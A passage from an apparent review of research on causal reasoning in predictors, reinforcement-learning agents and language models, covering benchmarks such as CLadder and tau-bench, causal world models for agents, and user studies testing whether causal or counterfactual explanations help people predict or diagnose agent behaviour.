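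A second ICLR paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), examines why boosting copes well with such data. Boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, adds small models one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The paper proves that this process implicitly divides the data into groups within which predictions stay reliable when hidden confounders shift. If that explains boosting's success, an ordinary learner can obtain some of the benefit that people expect from causal methods without being given a causal graph.

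### From predicting to acting

A predictor can use an effect as a clue, but an agent often has to predict what will happen if it changes something. Suppose an agent's goal in the two-cue example is a yes answer, and it can set one of the cues. Setting the effect to yes leaves the probability of a yes answer at 50%, whereas setting the cause to yes raises it to 70% if no confounder links the cause and the answer. The effect is therefore useless for choosing this action, although it is the better clue. Similarly, high blood pressure helps to predict diabetes, but lowering it does not cure the disease.

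The results on prediction apply more directly to agents whose actions do not affect the outcome, such as a program that labels X-rays, but even then they cover only the shifts in the data. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents that adapt to a very wide range of interventions, so it does not imply that causal features must predict better when a model moves from one state to another.

An agent's own actions can also cause shifts in the data. The brake light that misled the imitation learner became useless as a clue once the learner started driving. Moving a model to another hospital rarely makes a clue fail so completely. Prediction benchmarks may therefore underestimate how much causal knowledge matters to agents.

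The closest evidence to a practical application comes from intensive care. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Its models predicted circulatory failure up to 8 hours ahead, kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead, and two related blood measurements. Drugs that raise blood pressure should do so in every hospital, but how strongly their use correlates with deaths depends on each hospital's prescribing policy.

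Anchor regression penalises a model whose predictions are systematically too high in some databases and too low in others. For continuous outcomes, it minimises

Σ (outcome − prediction)² + (γ − 1) × Σₑ nₑ × (average error in database e)²

where nₑ is the number of records in database e. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and larger values put more weight on consistency between databases. The method does not force the model to use only causes, so it can keep a useful effect. Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for boosted trees.

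Anchor regression's penalty on unstable relationships improved predictions in databases not used for training. The gains were greatest for the hospitals that differed most from those in the training data, as causal theory would predict. However, anchor regression relies on assumptions too weak to identify causes, so the result supports penalising unstable relationships but does not show that the model distinguishes causes from other predictors.

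Londschien and colleagues also found that outside data are most useful when a hospital has few records of its own. With somewhat more local data, refitting a model trained on outside data works best, and with enough local data the outside records add nothing. A hospital that can collect its own data may therefore have little need for a method that generalises from outside data.

These models estimate risks from stored records and do not choose treatments. None of the studies on recorded data described here tests a deployed agent, so none shows that a causal method made a clinical or driving agent generalise better in use. The driving gains from human gaze data came from a simulator, and the method did not learn a causal model.

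## Tests on language models and agents that learn causal reasoning

The predictors in the previous section relied on causes that experts or search algorithms picked. An agent might instead learn during training how to find causes, then apply that skill to unfamiliar systems. Researchers have tested this with small networks and, more recently, with language models, which are networks trained to predict text. Other researchers give a language model a causal model and measure whether the agent then acts better.

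### A network that learns to experiment

In an early demonstration, *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a causal graph or rules of causal inference. In each episode, the network faced a new system of five variables, one of them hidden. In the main version, it had four steps in which it could set a visible variable to 5 and observe the other visible ones. It was then told which variable was being set to −5, picked a variable, and received that variable's value as its reward.

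After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 408 graphs, none of which had appeared in training, even with the variables reordered. The network therefore had to work out each graph during the episode from what it held in memory.

Correlations can mislead in this task. Suppose one variable is the only cause of another, with an effect of −1 and equal noise in both. Seeing the second variable at −5 suggests that the first is at about 2.5. But setting the second to −5 gives no information about the first, which still averages zero.

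In another version, the network could not intervene and only saw cases in which a variable of its choice happened to be 5. It still earned more than a calculation that used the exact correlations but ignored causal direction. The advantage appeared only when the variable that the program set had a cause, because only then does observing a value have different implications from setting it. Networks that could intervene did better still when there was a hidden confounder. In a third version, the network had to pick the variable that would have been highest on the previous step under a different intervention, with the same noise. Training on this task helped only when several variables tied on average and the noise decided between them.

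In all three versions, networks that chose what to examine beat networks that examined variables at random. The gains appeared only where causal reasoning should matter, so a simpler strategy probably doesn't explain them. The result also fits the theorem that highly adaptable agents must have learned a causal model. However, the network practised on an enormous number of puzzles whose rewards depended on causes, and the test graphs came from the same generator as the training graphs. The counterfactual version was also relatively easy in principle, because its equations add the noise as a separate term and the network could mostly work it out from the observed values.

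### Learning from somebody else's experiments

An agent may not need to experiment during training if its training data contain experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first set each of five variables, then used the results to raise a target variable. In the recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, but in the test E depended mainly on D. The agents ran their own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's strategy more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used correlations.

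These imitators avoided the causal confusion of the driver that relied on a brake light, probably because they could see the experimental results that the expert's choices depended on. They also gathered new evidence in each new system. Follow-up tests showed that they needed to intervene in the new system and that observing it was not enough.

Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit recorded data stays at the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively received data can include the results of other people's interventions. The text on which language models train is full of interventions, outcomes and explanations, as in scientific papers that report experiments. Their argument is consistent with Pearl's hierarchy, since the causal information still comes from interventions, but it removes one reason to assume that language models cannot have causal information.

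Explanations can change how agents generalise by supplying information that the recordings lack. In a task with objects of different colours, shapes and textures, the rewarded object was unique in all three properties throughout training, so the rewards alone didn't show which property mattered. Agents that also had to predict sentences about the object's shape later chose the object with the unique shape, while those that predicted sentences about its texture chose the one with the unique texture. This doesn't show that an agent's explanation of its own choice would be faithful.

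The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experiments in which one of two features mattered. The model could then solve episodes in which a third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that gave good results on the first two features, so this shows only what the model could do with a strong prompt.

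### Reinforcement learning on causal questions

Language models now usually receive further training after learning to predict text. In one method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to give the answer directly, without any reasoning.

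Each question described a graph of ten yes-or-no variables with all its probabilities and asked for a new probability at one of Pearl's three levels. There were 8,000 training questions per level, and the test used different graphs. In one intervention question, v₅ is 0 with probability 0.49, and once v₂ has been set to 0, v₁ is 0 with probability 0.83 or 0.22, depending on v₅. The answer is

P(v₁ = 0 | do(v₂ = 0)) = 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51 = 0.52

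An answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true value, so a model could not score well by guessing yes or no. Because the question supplied the whole causal model, the test measured derivation and calculation rather than knowledge of causes. This also made questions about interventions easier than questions about observations, the reverse of the usual order, because an observation requires inference back to its causes and an intervention does not.

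When training and test questions came from the same level, reinforcement learning beat direct answers on association and intervention questions for the two larger models. It did worse on counterfactual questions for every model, and worse at all levels for the smallest. When the training and test levels differed, reinforcement learning did better for the two larger models.

Before training, the smallest model tried to calculate step by step but rarely succeeded. Training taught it to guess a number instead. The larger models learned to sum over one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one huge sum, and made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. Another language model found these patterns in samples of 80 solutions per level. The first author agreed with it on 37 of 40 strategies but only 25 of 30 judgements about errors.

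No model tried the standard method for counterfactual questions, which places a copy of the causal graph beside the original, with both sharing the same noise. Describing this method in the prompt made little difference. The difficulty lay in carrying out the method as well as knowing about it, since counterfactual questions could involve up to 30 relevant variables.

Writing out the reasoning accounts for part of the advantage. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model told to reason, with no further training, beat the same model fine-tuned to answer directly. Reinforcement learning improved the results further, most of all on complex questions. The improvement did generalise to new graphs, but only narrowly, because these had the same size and format as the old ones.

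### High scores and the patterns behind them

Newer models do far better on CLadder, the best-known test of formal causal reasoning. A program generates its yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and short stories, covering all three levels. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) generated 9,866 new questions and compared OpenAI's models with a random forest, a simple classifier that averages many decision trees. The forest was trained on other questions from the same generator and used only surface features, such as question length, certain words and the order of the numbers.

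| Model | All questions | Collider bias | Counterfactuals without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct answers | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |

The forest scored 86.8% by using patterns, without any causal reasoning. Some of CLadder's questions test collider bias, in which looking only at cases with a particular effect can make two independent causes of that effect appear related. These questions always ask whether one cause affects the other, so the answer is "no", or "yes" if the question contains "not". Many questions about average effects give the chance of an outcome without a treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment increases that chance. Comparing the first two numbers almost always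 gives the right answer, even if the question lists five more.

Language models can learn such patterns too. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 16,000 CLadder questions and over 94% afterwards. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Clarke and colleagues also removed the graph and background from the questions, and accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Nobody could calculate the answers once all the probabilities were removed, but the models still scored well above 50%. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

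The researchers conclude that learned patterns most likely explain the high scores. They show convincingly that a high CLadder score does not prove causal reasoning, but some results in their table count against the stronger conclusion. On counterfactuals without randomness, the forest is at chance and the reasoning models score about 94%, so the forest's patterns cannot explain the models' scores. On collider questions, a model that had learned the generator's pattern would score 100%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 70%. Common sense may also explain some correct answers to incomplete questions, because the stories often make the direction of an effect obvious.

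Results on a second test, CounterBench, are hard to interpret. On its counterfactual questions, which use abstract names, every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48% and 53%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest scored 79%. This is evidence against the idea that the language models transfer a general skill, and also against the idea that they use the same patterns as the forest. That such different models scored nearly the same suggests a problem with the prompt, which required a one-word answer, or with how the models understood the questions.

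Open-ended questions give models less chance to exploit patterns in yes-or-no answers. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on working out the long-term consequences of hypothetical changes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. All these tests grade answers, but an agent that answers causal questions correctly may still fail to use that knowledge when it acts.

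### Predicting what an agent's own actions will do

Designers can also give a language-model agent a causal model to consult. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper released in October 2026, Song and Cai (2027) study agents that operate several connected services, such as payment and delivery in an online shop. Suppose staff confirm payments early for valued customers, whose parcels also ship faster. A world model trained on the records may then predict that confirming any payment early will speed up delivery.

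Their first theorem measures this error. In a system with linear effects and normally distributed noise, the best predictor from observational records is off by γVμ after an intervention. Here γ is the strength of the hidden factor, V describes how it enters the outcome, and μ is the shift in its expected value that the predictor gets wrong. The average squared error is therefore at least

γ² ‖Vμ‖²

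With γ = 0.5 and Vμ = 2, the prediction is off by 1.

The second theorem describes how the error affects later services. The total effect T is found by multiplying the effects along each causal path and adding the results. If an error of 1 passes through effects of 0.8 and 0.5, it becomes 0.4 and adds 0.16 to the squared error. A second path whose effects multiply to −0.4 would cancel the 0.4.

Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies that this error disappears if the model observes everything the recorded actions were based on. A language-model agent that learns from its own logs may meet this condition, since its prompt contains the inputs it acted on. The theorems explain when a causal model could help, but they do not show that ordinary agent benchmarks contain such confounding.

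### Building the graph and checking actions

Song and Cai's system, Causal Compose, has each service record its actions and the changes that follow. It looks for actions in one service that are repeatedly followed by changes in another, checks the direction and delay, and draws a causal arrow where the evidence supports one. It predicts the result of an action by passing the effect along these arrows from one service's model to the next.

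The system can also control the agent. The language model proposes an action, and the controller checks the action's prerequisites and predicted effects and sends unsuitable actions back for revision. After an action, the controller compares the result with the prediction and gives the difference to the language model for its next decision.

The third theorem concerns the search for arrows. If each true arrow gets at least N tests, the relevant action occurs in a test with probability at least q, and the system detects the response with probability at least r, then

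P(at least one true arrow is missing) ≤ number of true arrows × exp(−N q r)

For ten arrows, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 14 tests per arrow keep this risk below 4%. But the theorem's rule accepts an arrow after a single positive test, and the theorem does not limit the number of false arrows. If two unrelated services appear to match in 5% of tests, the rule has a 51% chance of connecting them within 14 tests. The fifth theorem, which guarantees that enough tests will find every true arrow, does not limit false arrows either, so a graph containing every possible arrow would satisfy it.

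According to the fourth theorem, a causal model with all the true arrows keeps its advantage if

γ² ‖TVμ‖² > ε × (sum of the sizes of the total effects)²

where ε is the largest average squared error of any service's own model. In the example, the left side is 0.16. If the total effects sum to 2, the condition holds for ε = 0.01, which gives 0.04, but not for ε = 0.05, which gives 0.20. The sixth theorem covers errors that circulate repeatedly. If each round multiplies an error by 0.5, the total approaches twice the original error. At 0.9 it approaches ten times, and at 1 or more it can grow without limit.

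Simulations built to match the theory gave results consistent with it. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the squared error of the model trained on observed sequences grew from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed near 0.04. The causal model's advantage roughly halved when the observed action became a good indicator of the hidden factor.

### How much the graph contributed

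Song and Cai then tested language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on tau-bench, in which agents use software tools to serve customers.

| Agent | ALFWorld | tau-bench, retail | tau-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| World model from observed sequences | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Hand-written task structure, no framing or control | 45.52% | 38.10% | 19.05% |
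| Causal model without interventions | – | 23.81% | 13.66% |
| True causal graph | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| "Full Prompt" variant | – | 54.29% | 38.57% |
| Complete system | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

On ALFWorld, the complete system scores almost eight percentage points higher than the agent without a world model, but the true graph by itself raised the number of solved tasks only from 56 to 57 out of 134. The complete system's lead is uncertain, because two equally good agents could easily differ by six points on 134 independent tasks. The complete system's score, unlike all the others, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it may be an average over several runs.

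On the retail tasks, the true graph accounts for 14 of the 17 points that separate the complete system from an agent without a world model. On the airline tasks, it accounts for fewer than 6 of 21 points, and the model trained on observed sequences beat it. The causal model without interventions did worse than the agent without a world model in both domains.

Prompting had large effects. The "Full Prompt" variant came within 0.6 points of the complete system in both domains, so the rest of the system added almost nothing. A variant without what the paper calls the constraint verb lost 6 points in retail and 11 in airline. In a separate tau-bench test, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised the success rate from 45% to 75% for the agent with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for an agent with a discovered graph. Immediate feedback added 10 points in another comparison.

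The larger gain with the true graph may mean that an accurate graph helps once the agent attends to the right part of it. But the comparison doesn't include an agent with the highlighted goal and no graph, which might have improved just as much. The samples may also be small, since scores of 45%, 60% and 75% would fit a test of 20 tasks, in which case the results with the two graphs would differ by three tasks. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as "targeted diagnostic comparisons".

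Prompting, action checks and feedback therefore probably explain most of the gain on ALFWorld and the airline tasks, while causal structure may explain a larger share on the retail tasks. A better test would give the system a false graph and keep the prompt, checks and feedback the same, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did with their simulated robot. These comparisons also don't change how the services work after the system builds its graph, so they measure task success rather than generalisation to new conditions.

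The controller makes some decisions easier to explain. If it rejects a refund because the order has not been cancelled, the missing cancellation is the actual reason the refund did not go ahead. The language model's reasons for proposing the refund remain hidden.

### A causal simulator for a language model

In an independent study, *Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024), Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues found much larger gains in prediction. They trained a causal world model on images and descriptions of actions, such as "you moved the blue car". The model separates each image into variables and predicts how an action changes them. A small set of labelled images links these variables to names, so the model can describe its predictions in words. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, then uses the world model as a simulator for planning.

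The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with Llama 3's own in a small grid world with cars and traffic lights, and in a simulated kitchen.

| Environment and number of actions | Causal world model | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 1 | 95.4% | 39.1% |
| Grid world, 8 | 75.8% | 0.5% |
| Kitchen, 1 | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| Kitchen, 4 | 63.0% | 11.0% |

Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate, and the language model's accuracy falls much faster than the simulator's. Gkountouras and colleagues report on their project page that the simulator's advantage in planning also grows as plans get longer. But the simulator correctly predicted the result of picking up an object in the kitchen only 43% of the time, against 69% for the language model. The researchers suggest that this is because the simulator treats an object's three coordinates as independent.

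They write that their comparison isolates the benefit of causal understanding, but the two predictors had very different information. The grid-world simulator trained on a million images from that environment, while the language model received a description of the rules and two examples. A conventional world model trained on the same images might have closed much of the gap. Song and Cai did include non-causal world models, and the advantage of the true graph over them varied from task to task.

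The simulator's predictions are easy to read, such as the blue car's future position and whether the light will be green. A person can compare them with what happens and find out which variable the simulator got wrong. But the predictions don't reveal how Llama 3 uses them to choose a plan.

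## Studies of whether causal explanations help people

Researchers have tested whether causal explanations help people understand agents, but their studies measure different things. Some measure whether people like an explanation or trust the agent. Others test whether people can predict the agent's next action, name its goal or notice that it is faulty. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. For example, someone who knows that a self-driving car brakes for pedestrians can predict most of its behaviour, but may not foresee that it will miss a pedestrian in the dark.

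### Answering "why" and "why not" from a graph

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) generate explanations from an action influence model, a causal graph of the environment in which each arrow is labelled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. The number of supply depots and barracks affects the size of the army when the agent trains soldiers, and the army earns reward by destroying enemy units and buildings. The researchers draw the graph by hand. While the agent trains, they fit an equation for each variable and each action that affects it, using regression on the agent's recorded experience.

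To answer "Why did you do A?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports only the variable that the action changes first and the variables that directly produce the reward, because a long chain could overwhelm the reader. To answer "Why not B?", it estimates what the variables would have been if B had been the best choice, and reports only those that differ from the actual situation.

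Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. Barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had 3 supply depots and everything else were the same. The program answers that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer leaves out the number 3, which would have helped the viewer predict when the agent would switch to barracks.

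The equations describe how actions change the game, not how the policy chooses between them, so an explanation can describe the environment correctly and still be wrong about the agent. Madumal and colleagues therefore tested whether the model could predict the agent's choices by selecting the action linked to the largest predicted change. This matched the agent's choice 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but at most 72.1% for a simulated moon lander and 56.9% for a walking robot.

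### Better predictions without more trust

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 online participants into four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft agent. Three groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. One of these was told only which variables an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, and one of them got a version with a more detailed graph. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

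| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variables | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Simpler causal explanation | 10.9 | 5.5 |

Participants given the simpler causal explanation did significantly better than those given no explanation and those given the list of relevant variables. The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. Participants did slightly worse on the half of the tasks that required combining causal chains they had seen separately than on the half where they had already seen the relevant chain.

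On five-point scales, people rated the simpler causal explanations 0.7 to 1 point higher than the relevant variables for completeness, detail and satisfaction. They did not rate their understanding significantly higher, although their predictions were better. The explanations also did not significantly change any of the four measures of trust. The researchers suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case an explanation that increased trust would have been misleading.

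The experiment is good evidence that a causal explanation can improve predictions, but it doesn't show that participants learned about this agent. They may have learned how StarCraft works and assumed that the agent plays sensibly. A group that studied the same graph as a guide to the game, without explanations of the agent's choices, would have separated these possibilities. People who know the game can predict what a competent agent will do, but they can't tell from that knowledge where an agent will play badly.

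### A graph learned after training

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds its causal graph from recordings of a trained agent rather than by hand. In its main example, the strategy game MicroRTS, two players gather resources, build barracks and produce fighting units. Experts first choose the variables, such as the number of enemy barracks. For each pair of variables, a model made of many small decision trees predicts how the second will change, given the first and all the remaining variables. The program then estimates the effect of raising the first variable and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. One graph summarises all the recorded games, while a local graph shows the strength of each effect in a single situation.

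The effects are causal only if the chosen variables include all common causes, and unit counts leave out the units' positions. The method can also miss real causes. Bases produce workers and barracks produce "Heavy" units, but in one example the graph has no arrow from the agent's bases to its workers or from enemy barracks to enemy Heavy units. Both arrows appear under a less strict threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the local graphs matched the agents' behaviour by predicting each action from the variables with arrows pointing to it.

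| Environment | Linear model | Single decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing a pole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel, two-player table tennis | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL beat the single tree by 2 to 6 percentage points in every environment except CartPole, where the single tree did better. This lead may come from combining many trees rather than from the graph. The comparison can't separate the two, because it doesn't include the same kind of ensemble without a graph. The test also covered only situations in which the graph gave the action at least one cause.

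Eight experienced strategy game players then used the graphs while thinking aloud. When predicting what would happen next in MicroRTS, they gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the local graph and 4 out of 8 without it. Without the graph, they could look at earlier moments of the game and at SHAP values, a standard score for how much each input contributed to a model's output. If the graph made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 8% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons. One question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy produced more Heavy units. A player could look for the answer in the graph's arrows without understanding how the agent makes decisions.

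The players rated the local graphs above 4 out of 5 for understanding and satisfaction, and gave similar ratings for trust. They did not rate any other methods this way, so the scores can't show an advantage over them. A pair of arrows indicating that more Heavy units lead to fewer ranged units, and vice versa, confused one player. The experimenter had to explain that this was a trade-off in production.

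CausalXRL still depends on experts to choose the variables used in its explanations. Zhang and colleagues propose that experts suggest variables independently, discuss disagreements over recorded games and then vote. This may produce better variables than one researcher would choose, but explanations cannot include anything the experts left out. The researchers also describe the graph as a readable substitute for the policy's behaviour, not a reconstruction of the agent's internal reasoning.

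### The smallest change that changes the action

A counterfactual explanation shows how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. For a policy π that chose action a in situation s, the aim is to find a situation s′ such that

π(s′) = a′, with s′ as close as possible to s

where a′ is some other action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, give the example of a Pacman agent that takes a detour to a pill. If the agent takes the direct route once the ghost is removed from the picture, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

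These counterfactuals describe what the agent would have done in a different situation, whereas those used in training change the action. To find out what it would have done, someone only needs to give the policy the new situation as input and observe its choice. Neither that person nor the agent needs a causal model of the environment.

Finding a realistic s′ is harder when the situation is an image. Huber and colleagues sort game images by the action the agent chose, then train a network to turn images from one group into images from another. Training penalises unrealistic images and changes that the network can't reverse. The resulting images made the agent choose the intended action only 46 to 70% of the time, depending on the agent. The earlier method that Olson and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*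 (2021) succeeded 17 to 28% of the time.

Huber and colleagues then tested both methods on people. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards, so that one mainly hunted blue ghosts, one collected power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and picked the object that mattered most to it. They then chose which agent they would want to play for them, either to score points or to survive.

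| Explanation | Participants | Agents understood, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older counterfactual method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New counterfactual method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new method significantly improved people's understanding of the agents' strategies, but neither method helped them choose the right agent. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. The explanations also did not make people more satisfied. Those who saw the older method's images were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none, and some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

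The gain in understanding may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the new method but nobody from the group without explanations. Some exclusions were for never looking at the counterfactual images, a test that could not apply to the group without explanations, so the remaining users of the new method may have been more attentive than that group. It is also surprising that the images helped, because each was labelled with the action the agent would supposedly take, and about half of such labels would be wrong for these Pacman agents if the images in the study were typical.

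People may also not find the closest alternative the most useful. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that it matched their preferred explanation in only 64% of cases. That study concerned predictions rather than agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations to agents trained by reinforcement learning only in settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, which are simple environments.

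### Confident but wrong

People's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to what they learned from it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify which of four goals Ms. Pacman agents were pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual.

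| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Map of the most influential parts of the image | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than chance with the description. Only the video gave results clearly above chance for all four goals. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. The comparison has no group without explanations, but it shows that an ordinary video of behaviour can be more informative than more technical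 explanations. A test of causal explanations should therefore include such a video as a baseline.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding show people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works in practice. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault. A study of preferences does not measure this. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), for example, asked 17 people whether they preferred causal or counterfactual explanations of events in smart environments. In scenes where nobody could have changed the relevant conditions, the two kinds of explanation differed only in their wording.

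### More stable than random numbers

Some evaluations involve no people at all. In their Study E, da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a model to predict the next state of CartPole or LunarLander from the current state and action. They then calculated the importance of each input as

importance of input i = average of |∂(predicted next state) / ∂(input i)|

which measures how strongly a small change in the input would change the predicted next state. They report that these scores varied 82% less between similar situations than random scores did, and describe the explanations as more trustworthy than correlational ones.

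Random scores are a very weak baseline. The survey describes this baseline as giving every input the same importance, but scores that are always equal would not vary. The reported variances of 0.076 and 0.074 are close to 0.083, the variance of random numbers drawn between 0 and 1. An explanation that always named the pole's angle would score better on stability than the causal method, even if the agent ignored the angle.

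The policy does not appear in the formula either, so in the same situations the method would give the same scores for an expert agent and for one that always pushes the cart to the left. The survey says causal explanations "faithfully reflect agent reasoning" because they come from the decision-making model, but Study E's explanations come from a model of the environment. That model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the actual next states, which is useful for asking what another action would do. But states change little from one step to the next in these tasks, so even a model that predicted no change might achieve a high correlation.

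Study E therefore tests neither faithfulness nor human understanding. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanations of reinforcement learning agents, measures faithfulness and stability separately. It also warns that relying too much on human ratings may reward persuasive explanations, so replacing Study E's stability measure with a satisfaction survey would not be enough.

### Finding the faulty agent

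Olson and colleagues gave people a more practical task, identifying a faulty agent. They trained two agents to play the video game Space Invaders, but one could not see its own ship. The agents' average scores were almost equal, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and guessed which was faulty, then studied 20 counterfactual explanations and guessed again. Half of the participants saw images from the researchers' generating network, and the other half saw the most similar real game image in which the agent had acted differently.

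| Source of the counterfactual images | Correct before | Correct after | Identified the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating network | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Most similar real image | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The real images did not help people find the faulty agent, though the fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. These images often differed from the original in many ways, which hid the relevant change. Yet all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, even those who answered wrongly after seeing them.

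The generated images helped more because, for the agent that couldn't see its own ship, they never moved the ship. But when Huber and colleagues later tested the method on the same two agents, its images produced the intended action less than a fifth of the time. The researchers suggest that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which is enough to expose this particular fault. People can therefore reach a correct conclusion from explanations that are mostly wrong about what the agent would do.

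Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether people could find the cause of an agent's failure. The agent learned to make coffee in one fixed layout of a simple two-dimensional world. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed objects to make it fail. Their world model could also run backwards, from a desired next state and action to the state that should have come before, so it could draw the situation in which the agent would have taken the right action.

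Seventy people saw videos and still images of four failures, and 37 of them also saw these drawings. To name the cause, they had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both. People with the drawings were right in 65% of cases, and people without them in 27%. Those with the drawings did better on all four kinds of failure, but only 27% of them found the cause when the researchers had removed an object that the recipe did not require. The drawings also increased satisfaction and trust and reduced reported effort, without making people take longer.

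The randomised study found a large benefit, but its agent was unusually easy to explain. The agent had been trained in only one layout, so a drawing of what it expected would largely show that layout, and people could find the cause by comparing two pictures. A plain image of the training layout might have helped just as much. An agent trained in many layouts would have no single expected layout to draw for comparison.

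Participants in this study also knew that something had gone wrong. Olson and colleagues set a harder task, because their faulty agent played well, but they too told participants that one of the two agents had a fault. Someone supervising a working agent gets no such hint and needs to know in advance which situations it will handle badly. None of these user studies asked people to predict that.

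## Experiments that intervene on an agent's internals

Most explanations in the user studies describe an agent's behaviour or its environment, so people can learn from them without finding out how the network chooses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside a trained network, mainly through interventions. They can set any number inside the network to any value and rerun the same input.

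### Copying one value from another run

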